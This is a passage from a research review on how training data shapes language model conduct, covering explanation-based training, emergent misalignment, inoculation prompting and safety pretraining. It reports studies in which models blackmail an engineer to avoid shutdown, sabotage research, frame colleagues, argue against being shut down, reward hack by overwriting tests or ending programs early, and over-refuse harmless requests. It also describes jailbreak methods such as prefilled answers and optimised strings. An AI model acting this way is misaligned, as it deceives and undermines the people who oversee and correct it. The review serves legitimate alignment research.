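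Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' student models didn't have this problem, perhaps because they had to write out a full solution. The researchers also argue that the corrected answers don't copy the critiques, since the two share only 5.7 per cent of their two-word sequences. That is weak evidence in mathematics, where the numbers matter more than the phrasing. For example, the corrected nitride answer repeats all three results from the critique.

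Another experiment varied how many of the attempts were right. The student averaged 36.8 per cent when every critique dealt with a wrong attempt, 38.6 when every critique approved a right one, and 39.9 with equal numbers of each. A judge model had rated the critiques of wrong attempts as more informative, so more information about errors didn't by itself make better training data. But the corrected answers also differed between these sets, so the critiques may not have caused the difference in scores.

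### Explanations as something to write

In Critique-Guided Distillation, the student only reads the critique. When a model also has to write the explanation, some of the benefit may come from the extra text itself. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate how natural the replies in a conversation sound. They trained it on ratings alone, on ratings with explanations, and on ratings with random words instead of explanations. The table gives the average squared error over seven test sets (lower is better).

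| Text that accompanied the rating in training | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words taken from the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Jumbled words from the explanations produced nearly half the improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from fitting the ratings too closely. The vocabulary must also have carried some information, because words from the explanations helped more than words from a dictionary. Real explanations still worked clearly best, and their first 25 to 50 words were enough for most of the gain.

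Written reasons help less on other tasks. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that fine-tuning with them sometimes lowered performance, though it made the models' confidence match their accuracy better. The effect depended on the task's difficulty.

### Reasons for good conduct

The largest reported effect of giving reasons is on behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its own Claude models and in other developers' models. When acting as agents in fictional tests, the models sometimes pursued a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22 per cent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

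The researchers first generated scenarios, had the model respond to them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15 per cent, even though the scenarios were much like the tests.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. The model again behaved well in every transcript they kept, but wrote more about its values and the reasons for its choice. Training on the best set of these lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when all the datasets had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so their size doesn't explain the difference.

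This doesn't quite hold the right answer fixed. In a transcript without the extra instruction, an assistant that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. In one with the instruction, an assistant that could falsify performance data lists the rules this would break, then plans to document the situation openly and raise its objection through the proper channels. The second transcript gives more reasons, but it also sets a better example of what to do, and a model could learn from either.

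### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble the test may teach a model little beyond how to pass it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The current limit was set after an incident that cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have exploited the wait for approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

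Claude wrote these conversations itself, in stages:

1. It takes principles from its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and invents situations that would test them.
2. It drafts the user's message, then reviews and rewrites it to sound more like a real request.
3. It answers with the relevant part of the constitution in its instructions.
4. A new instance of Claude reads the conversation alongside that part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to follow it more closely.

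Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the misalignment rate to around 1 per cent. Training on scenarios resembling the test took 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to handle one kind of test.

Nearly all of the improvement depended on the final rewrite. Without it the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than no training, even though Claude could see the constitution when it wrote the first answers. Leaving out the rewrite of the user's message instead made almost no difference (2 per cent). But the final rewrite, like the revisions in Constitutional AI, can improve the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the 18-point difference can't be credited to explanation alone.

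All of this is indirect evidence about training on mistakes, because the training conversations mainly explain why good conduct is good. When they discuss a wrong action, it is usually one that the assistant considers and rejects, and they don't contain a bad answer followed by a critique. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues mixed approving and critical comments, and their results suggest that explaining a right answer and explaining a wrong one may teach somewhat different things.

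### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the principles without any conversations. They trained a base model on text resembling ordinary pretraining data, including invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and reports about the constitution, and then on a small set of ordinary chats. Training on a large collection of such documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI systems, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rate is much higher than 22 per cent because these experiments used a different model and only the blackmail test.

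The researchers chose stories partly because narration can give a character's reasons. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and had nothing to do with blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. However, the researchers admit that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. They didn't compare their stories with ones that showed the same actions without the reasons.

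The documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like that test. This brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. In summer 2026, Anthropic was using new simulations to look for such behaviour in frontier models from several developers, including itself.

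### A sentence that gives no reason

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used a trivial habit, drawing a box around the final answer, to test the idea behind Anthropic's work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with boxed answers, then asked it for things like gift advice, and it boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers. When every training solution also contained the formatting-code equivalent of "I always put my final answer in a box", the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. The rate was 97.4 per cent when they masked the boxed answers so that the model never trained on writing a box, which shows that it learned the habit from the sentence.

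But a sentence unrelated to boxes, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5 per cent. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5 and 62.5 per cent. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this result, which resembles Shah and colleagues' result with random words. It means that comparing examples with and without reasons can overstate the value of the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of 15 and 3 per cent has no filler control, but their ordinary transcripts already contained some reasoning, so the difference isn't simply between text and no text.

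For more complex traits, De la Fuente and Conmy used a stricter control. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that gave weight to animal suffering, and on versions that kept the practical recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with ordinary ones. The model expressed more concern for animals on new questions after training on the moral reasons. Both versions gave reasons, so the content of the reasons must account for at least some of the difference.

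The same procedure also worked for a trait that is undesirable in an assistant. The researchers trained a model on answers that explained why its continued operation was worth preserving, and it argued against being shut down or replaced more strongly than a model trained on purely practical arguments for continuity. In one test, the model acted as a university help desk assistant. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about a change of accounts, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

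## Is it better to correct harmful training examples or delete them?

A developer who finds harmful answers in a training set would normally delete them. Correcting them takes more work, because someone has to write a better answer to each question. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly in studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

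### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

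In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. The models learned to write the same answers but didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest this is because the assistant's behaviour no longer implies bad intentions. So the stated reason for an error can change what a model learns from it.

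The protection is incomplete, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples, then began each test question with a remark about preparing class materials. The model almost never gave misaligned answers without the remark, but gave them 7.1 per cent of the time with it. GPT-4o did so only 0.3 per cent of the time.

Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report OpenAI's experiments with wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that acting like an untrustworthy one makes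 all the bad answers more likely at once. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with such characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different data and models.

### Deleting or replacing the same answers

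Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats. Epifano picked a quarter of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had a Gemini model replace each one with a correct answer to the same question, of about the same length and tone. The rest of the training data stayed the same.

Each trained model then answered each of 56 open-ended questions 20 times. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that a judge model scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Epifano repeated the comparison twice, once with a tenth of the bad answers and once with half of them.

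| Share of bad answers changed | Misalignment after deletion (%) | Misalignment after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10 per cent | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25 per cent | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50 per cent | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Deleting bad advice hardly helped, even when half of it was gone. One likely reason is that the remaining examples were still more than enough to misalign the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that about 300 pieces of bad career advice made a model as misaligned as the full set of 5,900 did. Deleting a random fifth of the set barely changed the misalignment rate of 45 per cent. Deleting the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered it to 40 per cent, while deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

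Correcting bad answers leaves a smaller proportion of bad advice in the training data than deleting them does, because a good answer replaces each bad one. But the proportion can't fully explain why correction reduces misalignment more. After half the bad answers were deleted, bad advice made up 33 per cent of the data and the misalignment rate was 26.3 per cent. After a quarter were corrected, bad advice made up more of the data, 37.5 per cent, but the misalignment rate was lower, at 19.5 per cent. Epifano gave every model the same number of training steps, so the deletion runs repeated some examples. Even counting the repeats, training after the deletion included fewer bad answers than training after the correction.

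Correcting a quarter of the bad training answers also led to better medical advice than deleting them. The model's answers to 200 new medical questions scored 12.9 points higher out of 100.

The corrected examples in this experiment pair the task with the correction, as in ILF. They leave out the bad answer and any mention of it or what was wrong with it. Epifano didn't test whether keeping the bad answer as context, followed by a critique, would have worked better.

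The results also come from only three training runs per condition. At 25 per cent, correction beat deletion by 7.3 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 13.2. At 10 per cent, the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. Epifano trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single layer, so the result may not hold when developers train all of a model's parameters.

The advantage of correcting held in two replications that used the same small adapter. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers beat deleting them by 5.1 points with Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points with Qwen2.5-14B trained on risky financial advice.

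A further test, with a larger adapter, looked at reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The model's reward hacking was rated from 0 to 100. Deleting a quarter of the reward-hacking examples did not change this rating. Replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21.0 points more than deletion did, just short of the 21.3 points that Epifano had required in advance. This model never became broadly misaligned, so the result applies only to reward hacking, the behavior it was trained on.

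### Which part of the correction matters?

Rewording alone doesn't seem to help. When Epifano had a model paraphrase a tenth of the bad answers but keep the bad advice, the misalignment rate was 29.6 per cent, slightly higher than with no change. Using the correct answers from the original dataset instead lowered the rate to 25.1 per cent, about the same as with the Gemini model's corrections. With three runs each, these comparisons could miss differences of a few percentage points.

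Correct answers can help even if they answer different questions, though answering the same questions may help more. Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions. Over six runs, the misalignment rate averaged 3.8 points lower than after deletion alone and 5.1 points higher than after correction.

After the deletion, even adding answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets reduced misalignment, but mainly when a model had rewritten them. The rewritten versions of people's answers from the website Stack Exchange gave a misalignment rate of 21.8 per cent, while the originals gave 26.3 per cent, hardly better than deletion alone. Both sets answer the same questions, so the benefit must depend partly on how the answers are written. The rewritten answers may reinforce the way an assistant normally behaves.

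Epifano also told the rewriter to answer as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm. This lowered the rate by only another 0.85 points, too little to count as a difference under the rules set in advance. Kutasov and colleagues got a large benefit from telling a model to think about its values before it wrote training answers, but their scenarios involved serious ethical choices. A question about bicycles gives an assistant little opportunity to show or explain its values.

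If developers can't correct every harmful example, a judge model can help them choose which ones to correct. Correcting the quarter of the medical answers that a judge rated most harmful lowered the misalignment rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. With financial advice, there was no measurable difference between the judge's selection and a random one.

### Repairing a model that is already misaligned

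Correct data can also help after a model has been trained on harmful examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Correct data from another subject may therefore reduce the broader misalignment without removing the specific behaviour the model learned from the harmful examples.

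Epifano compared three kinds of repair on the models with a misalignment rate of 28.5 per cent. A short round of training on corrected medical answers lowered the rate to 2.4 per cent. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5 per cent, but ordinary chats lowered it only to 14.9 per cent. Before the repair, the misaligned model predicted ordinary chats well, with an average loss of 0.63, compared with 1.49 for the corrected answers. Epifano infers that the most useful repair data may be the data the model currently gets wrong.

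Such repairs may be less effective than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a model and even protect it from later bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. Epifano matched the length of the chat answers to that of the corrections, so length doesn't explain why the corrections worked better.

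A repaired model may still misbehave in situations that resemble its bad training. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3 per cent when they asked for answers in a Python template like those in the insecure code data. With the same template, the rate was only about 0.4 per cent when they trained the model on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary chats. Epifano didn't test for such triggers, so the corrected models could be less safe than they appeared in testing.

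### Keeping the bad answer but asking for it

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answer in the training example unchanged and adds an instruction that asks for bad behaviour. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions.

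Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 1 per cent normally and 50 per cent when told to be malicious. The loss on that answer is 4.61 without the instruction and 0.69 with it. Training with the instruction therefore puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour, and any change it does make can depend on the instruction. Requests for insecure code to use in a class probably have the same effect.

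Two findings support this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who studied the method separately in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions protected better if they made the original model more likely to misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that a control instruction that mentioned writing code, but not flawed code, gave no protection.

However, Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that part of the effect can have a simpler cause. If every training example begins with the same words, a model may show what it has learned only when it sees those words again. This can suppress useful as well as harmful behaviour. Varying the wording brought back the useful behaviour, but also some of the harmful behaviour.

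The instruction doesn't fully contain the harm either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and found that it gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 didn't.

Inoculation also doesn't teach the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation on answers that agree with users' false claims rarely learned to correct those claims. In contrast, replacing bad medical answers reduced misalignment and improved the model's medical advice. Inoculation is therefore more useful when a developer can't write corrections, or when the flawed examples also teach something worth keeping.

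### Putting the explanation in documents

Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts used in training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could protect a model in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 generated documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

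The documents led the model to speak favourably of reward hacking, even in debates with a critic, and to be more approving of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny combined the results of several tests into one score, where higher is worse. In one test the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague. The models trained on documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that trained with an instruction calling reward hacking acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

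Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents failed to break this link and may have strengthened it. To check whether documents can influence later learning, they wrote others saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After a model was trained on these and then learned to cheat, it cited consequences more often when answering ethical questions, so documents could create a new association even though they had not overridden the old one.

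The study used one model and one set of programming problems, with four or five runs per condition. It also used only 200 million tokens of documents, far fewer than pretraining uses, so a larger collection might work better. Even so, a model's agreement with an explanation appears to be poor evidence that the explanation will guide what it learns next.

Documents about misbehaviour can work better when the training prompt refers to them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a special research mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in that mode. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, telling it in an instruction that it was in that mode. When tested without the token, the model misbehaved 17 per cent of the time on subjects that the advice did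 not cover, compared with 41 per cent for a model that had the same instruction but not the documents.

The documents here gave an instruction its meaning but did not replace it. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented broad misalignment about as well as this method and prevented risky advice better. The benefit of the documents also did not appear reliably in a smaller and a larger model. Many of the documents show a harmful answer followed by a note on what is wrong with it, similar to the reflections other researchers have inserted into pretraining data.

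## Does commentary on harmful text teach a model to avoid what it describes?

Developers usually try to filter harmful text out of pretraining data. Some researchers instead leave it in and add comments, so that the model learns a judgement along with each harmful passage. As with the pen record, training on a passage and its comment makes the model more likely to produce each of them, so any benefit has to come from what the model learns from the comment about other situations.

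### Comments in the assistant's voice

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. A classifier rated every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the researchers added a reflection to each document rated 3 or higher and to an equal amount of randomly chosen safer text. In total, they added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the dataset.

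A Qwen model wrote the reflections, following a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. Each reflection appears at a random point in a text and responds only to what comes before it. The reflections average 53 tokens and give the assistant's view in the first person, often citing an article by number. If a forum post explained how to secretly read a partner's messages, the reflection might object that this violates the partner's privacy.

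The model trains on both the document and the reflection. A special marker precedes each reflection, and the same marker later opens the assistant's replies in chat. The reflections are meant to build up a character with known values, which chat training can then turn into the assistant. They can't work by changing how the model continues harmful text, because it learns to predict the rest of the document without access to the reflection.

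Minder and colleagues compared five models. The first trained on the untouched data, and the second had the loss masked on every document rated harmful, which amounts to filtering. The third trained on reflections throughout pretraining. The fourth trained on the same reflections only in the final stage, with the documents as masked context, and the fifth trained on them both early and late. All five were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 chats, with answers written by the Qwen model in the same reflective style.

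One test has 678 questions with four possible actions each, only one of which follows the constitution. Before fine-tuning, the model with reflections throughout scored 52.1 per cent and the model with untouched data 49.3, a difference that could be chance. After fine-tuning, they scored 66.7 and 55.2. (The question format changed between the two stages, so only the gaps are comparable.)

Another test uses moral dilemmas for AI systems, such as whether to report fabricated results in a drug trial or hide them so that patients keep a life-saving drug. The model with early reflections chose the risky option less often than the model with untouched data, by 2.8 points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points after it. Neither filtering nor late reflections alone brought any such improvement. The exception was dilemmas about whether to resist human changes to the AI's behaviour or goals, where the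 model trained on untouched data did best.

Late reflections alone were enough to help a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. All three models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the other two, and the model with only late reflections did at least as well as the one with only early ones.

### How much depends on later training?

The reflections had little visible effect until Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models, and the fine-tuning had to match the reflections. When they used the same requests with ordinary answers, the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Jailbreaks against the model with both early and late reflections succeeded 39 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 12 per cent after matching fine-tuning.

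Fine-tuning can't explain the whole effect, because all five models received it. The researchers also removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article at 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the model with untouched data never did. The model with early reflections must therefore have learned something about its values during pretraining.

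It is less clear how much of this concerns harmful text. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-rated 975 documents that the classifier had given the top score, it judged 61 per cent of them harmless and only 2.7 per cent severely harmful. Typical false positives were source code, safety data sheets and website registration records. The experiment therefore largely tests comments on ordinary text, and the filter removed a lot of harmless text from the filtered model's training data. The results also come from one training run per version, and the gain on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points in a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model.

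The researchers used the smaller model to test variations. On the constitution test, it scored 37 per cent with reflections throughout and 26 with untouched data, where guessing gives 25. Three changes brought the score back close to that of the untouched data:

- writing the reflections in the third person
- replacing them with neutral summaries
- masking the harmful documents and training only on their reflections.

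All three versions still resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the model with untouched data.

The third-person version matters most because its comments also evaluated the documents, but not in the assistant's voice. If those comments hardly helped, the model may learn its values from text written in the assistant's voice, and much less from evaluations of documents alone.

The masking result is harder to interpret. It seems to conflict with the experiments on agents, where masking errors helped. But filtering alone scored 30 per cent at this scale, so adding reflections to masked documents apparently brought no benefit. The scores are so close to chance that some of these differences are probably noise. Putting reflections only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, also weakened the results, but each version presumably had about half as many reflections.

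The design separates the effect of the comments from the effect of the documents fairly well, since the models train on the same text with and without comments. But every first-person reflection is also an example of the assistant behaving well, so the design can't distinguish the effect of criticism from the effect of good examples.

### A verdict after every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, use much shorter comments in a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe". An "Unsafe" label also names the type of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop there. They add the same labels to the answers used in fine-tuning. The finished assistant judges each request, then judges its own answer as it writes.

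In one attack, the researchers gave the model the opening words of an answer about breaking into a car. The model finished a sentence about making a wedge, labelled the sentence unsafe and stopped. It had learned to detect harmful text and stop, but an attacker could still get it to start writing a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, which already contained little harmful text. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers under two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the start of the answer. In the other, the attacker adds a string of characters that a program has optimised to prevent a refusal.

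| Where the model met the labels | Attacker starts the answer (%) | Optimised string (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 1.6 |

Labels in pretraining gave no protection if the fine-tuning data had no labels. Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained with labels completed harmful prompts 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the model pretrained without them. Fine-tuning without labels apparently removed this benefit. When the fine-tuning data did have labels, also using them in pretraining helped further, partly because the model recognised more harmful text. It detected 91.2 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4 per cent for the model trained with labels only in fine-tuning.

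Frequent labels worked best. In a model with 360 million parameters, the first attack succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time with a label every 100 words and 39.4 per cent with one every 300 words. The method kept its advantage in models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

The protection lasts only as long as the model keeps writing the labels. A developer who controls fine-tuning can keep it doing so by mixing in a few labelled examples and making every answer start with a label. Without these two measures, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 20.8 per cent after further training on school mathematics, and from 7.0 to 79.5 per cent after training on harmful examples.

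### Warnings that give away the answer

Li and colleagues also built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, to find out what models learn when their data contains no harmful instructions. A statement that drug B causes heart failure counts as useful information, but a statement that heart failure can be produced with drug B counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause it. A model might infer the second statement from the first.

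The researchers trained small models from scratch on different versions of the data and then taught them to refuse harmful questions. They tested the models by writing the beginning of the answer for them, and separately by fine-tuning them on harmless questions.

| Harmful statements in pretraining | Attacker starts the answer (%) | After harmless fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
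| Rewritten to call the outcome dangerous | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Removed, with safety labels added to the rest | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Removing the harmful statements wasn't enough, because the models could infer them. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. With labels, accuracy was 75.0 per cent.

The rewritten statements are the most direct test of whether criticism helps, and they did worse than deletion. This is probably because a warning about a drug's effects still describes those effects. Once an attack has got past the refusal, the model can use that information to answer, and the disapproving tone makes no difference.

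The labels performed far better, but the researchers had removed the harmful statements, so the labels weren't comments on them. The improvement came from the habit of checking, and pretraining contributed a lot to it. With labels only in fine-tuning, the first attack succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time instead of 7.6 per cent.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting worked better. They had a Llama model rewrite mildly to moderately harmful web pages to add context. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, above an invitation to post comments. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it comes from a painful and racist part of the country's history.

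For the most harmful pages, the researchers generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request and explains why. They then turned these conversations into educational articles with a moral lesson. The table shows the effect of adding each kind of text in turn. All the models had the same safety fine-tuning and then further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

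| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 38.8 |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8 |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0 |

Keeping only the safest pages was slightly worse than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They also believe the moral lessons teach the model why some content is harmful, but the experiment can't confirm this. Each row adds to the one above, so the lessons are never tested without the refusals, which are direct practice for the test. The new texts also replace the harmful originals, so the comparison doesn't show what criticism does when the harmful passage stays in place.

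The contrast with MedSafetyWorld may be due to how much harmful information remains after rewriting. In that artificial world, a harmful answer is a single fact that a warning can easily preserve, but a rewritten web page can discuss a crime without keeping the details someone would need to commit it.

Maini and colleagues left some harmful text in place, with a one-token warning scattered through it at random as the only commentary. The success rate fell to 8.4 per cent, but this figure also depends on software that looks ahead as the model writes and discards the continuations most likely to lead to the warning token. The warnings therefore help the software steer the model away from harmful text, but this doesn't mean the model has become less likely to write it on its own. Adding the warnings only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 per cent.

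The finished model may also refuse too many requests. Maini and colleagues found no such problem in their own test, but Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests, while their own small models refused at most 17.2 per cent. Li and colleagues describe it refusing to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate.

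The results differ on whether early training makes refusals last. Maini and colleagues' model lost little of its resistance after the mathematics training. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on chemistry, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Early reflections gave no clear protection against this rise. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples, one for every 20 chemistry examples, restored the refusals in all five models.

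### Descriptions of misbehaving AI

Text about AI systems raises a further problem, because a model may treat it as a description of itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Anthropic with two sets of invented documents. One set describes Claude as prone to reward hacking, while the other says Claude tries to do what users intend and never reward hacks. Both sets discuss the behaviour without showing an example of it.

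The researchers continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited reward hacking. Their largest model reward hacked 4.7 per cent of the time before this training, 9.1 per cent after training on claims that Claude reward hacks and 3.5 per cent after training on claims that it doesn't. For a separate model, Claude Haiku, the figures were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 per cent. Two other models each did not fit this pattern for one of the sets.

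The reassuring documents reduced the misconduct but made some of the reasoning behind it more common. In the largest model, the share of answers with private reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent after training on the other set. Hu and colleagues think the reassuring documents had this effect because some of them argue that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward.

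Later training removed the most serious effects. After minimal training in answer format, Haiku models trained on text about Claude's reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests for their code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for models that weren't. More realistic training reduced the rate to about zero. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. The benefit of the reassuring documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning.

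The two sets describe different behaviour by Claude, and neither consists of criticism of bad behaviour. The study shows that a description can influence a model's conduct without a demonstration, but it leaves open whether disapproval would cancel the effect. Jose and Stastny did vary the judgement, but they tested approval, and describing reward hacking as acceptable in the documents failed to protect their models.

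### Good examples against bad ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. They wrote questions that offer an AI a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. They then generated documents in which AI systems face similar choices. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data for two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

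| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Documents about bad behaviour had a modest effect, and only on the questions they covered. Documents about good behaviour helped far more, including on the other questions. These documents often describe an AI considering the bad action and explain why it rejects it, so they include some criticism of misconduct, but always with an example of what to do. Tice and colleagues didn't test the criticism and the example separately.

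Removing text about AI also helped. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that critical articles caused the problem.

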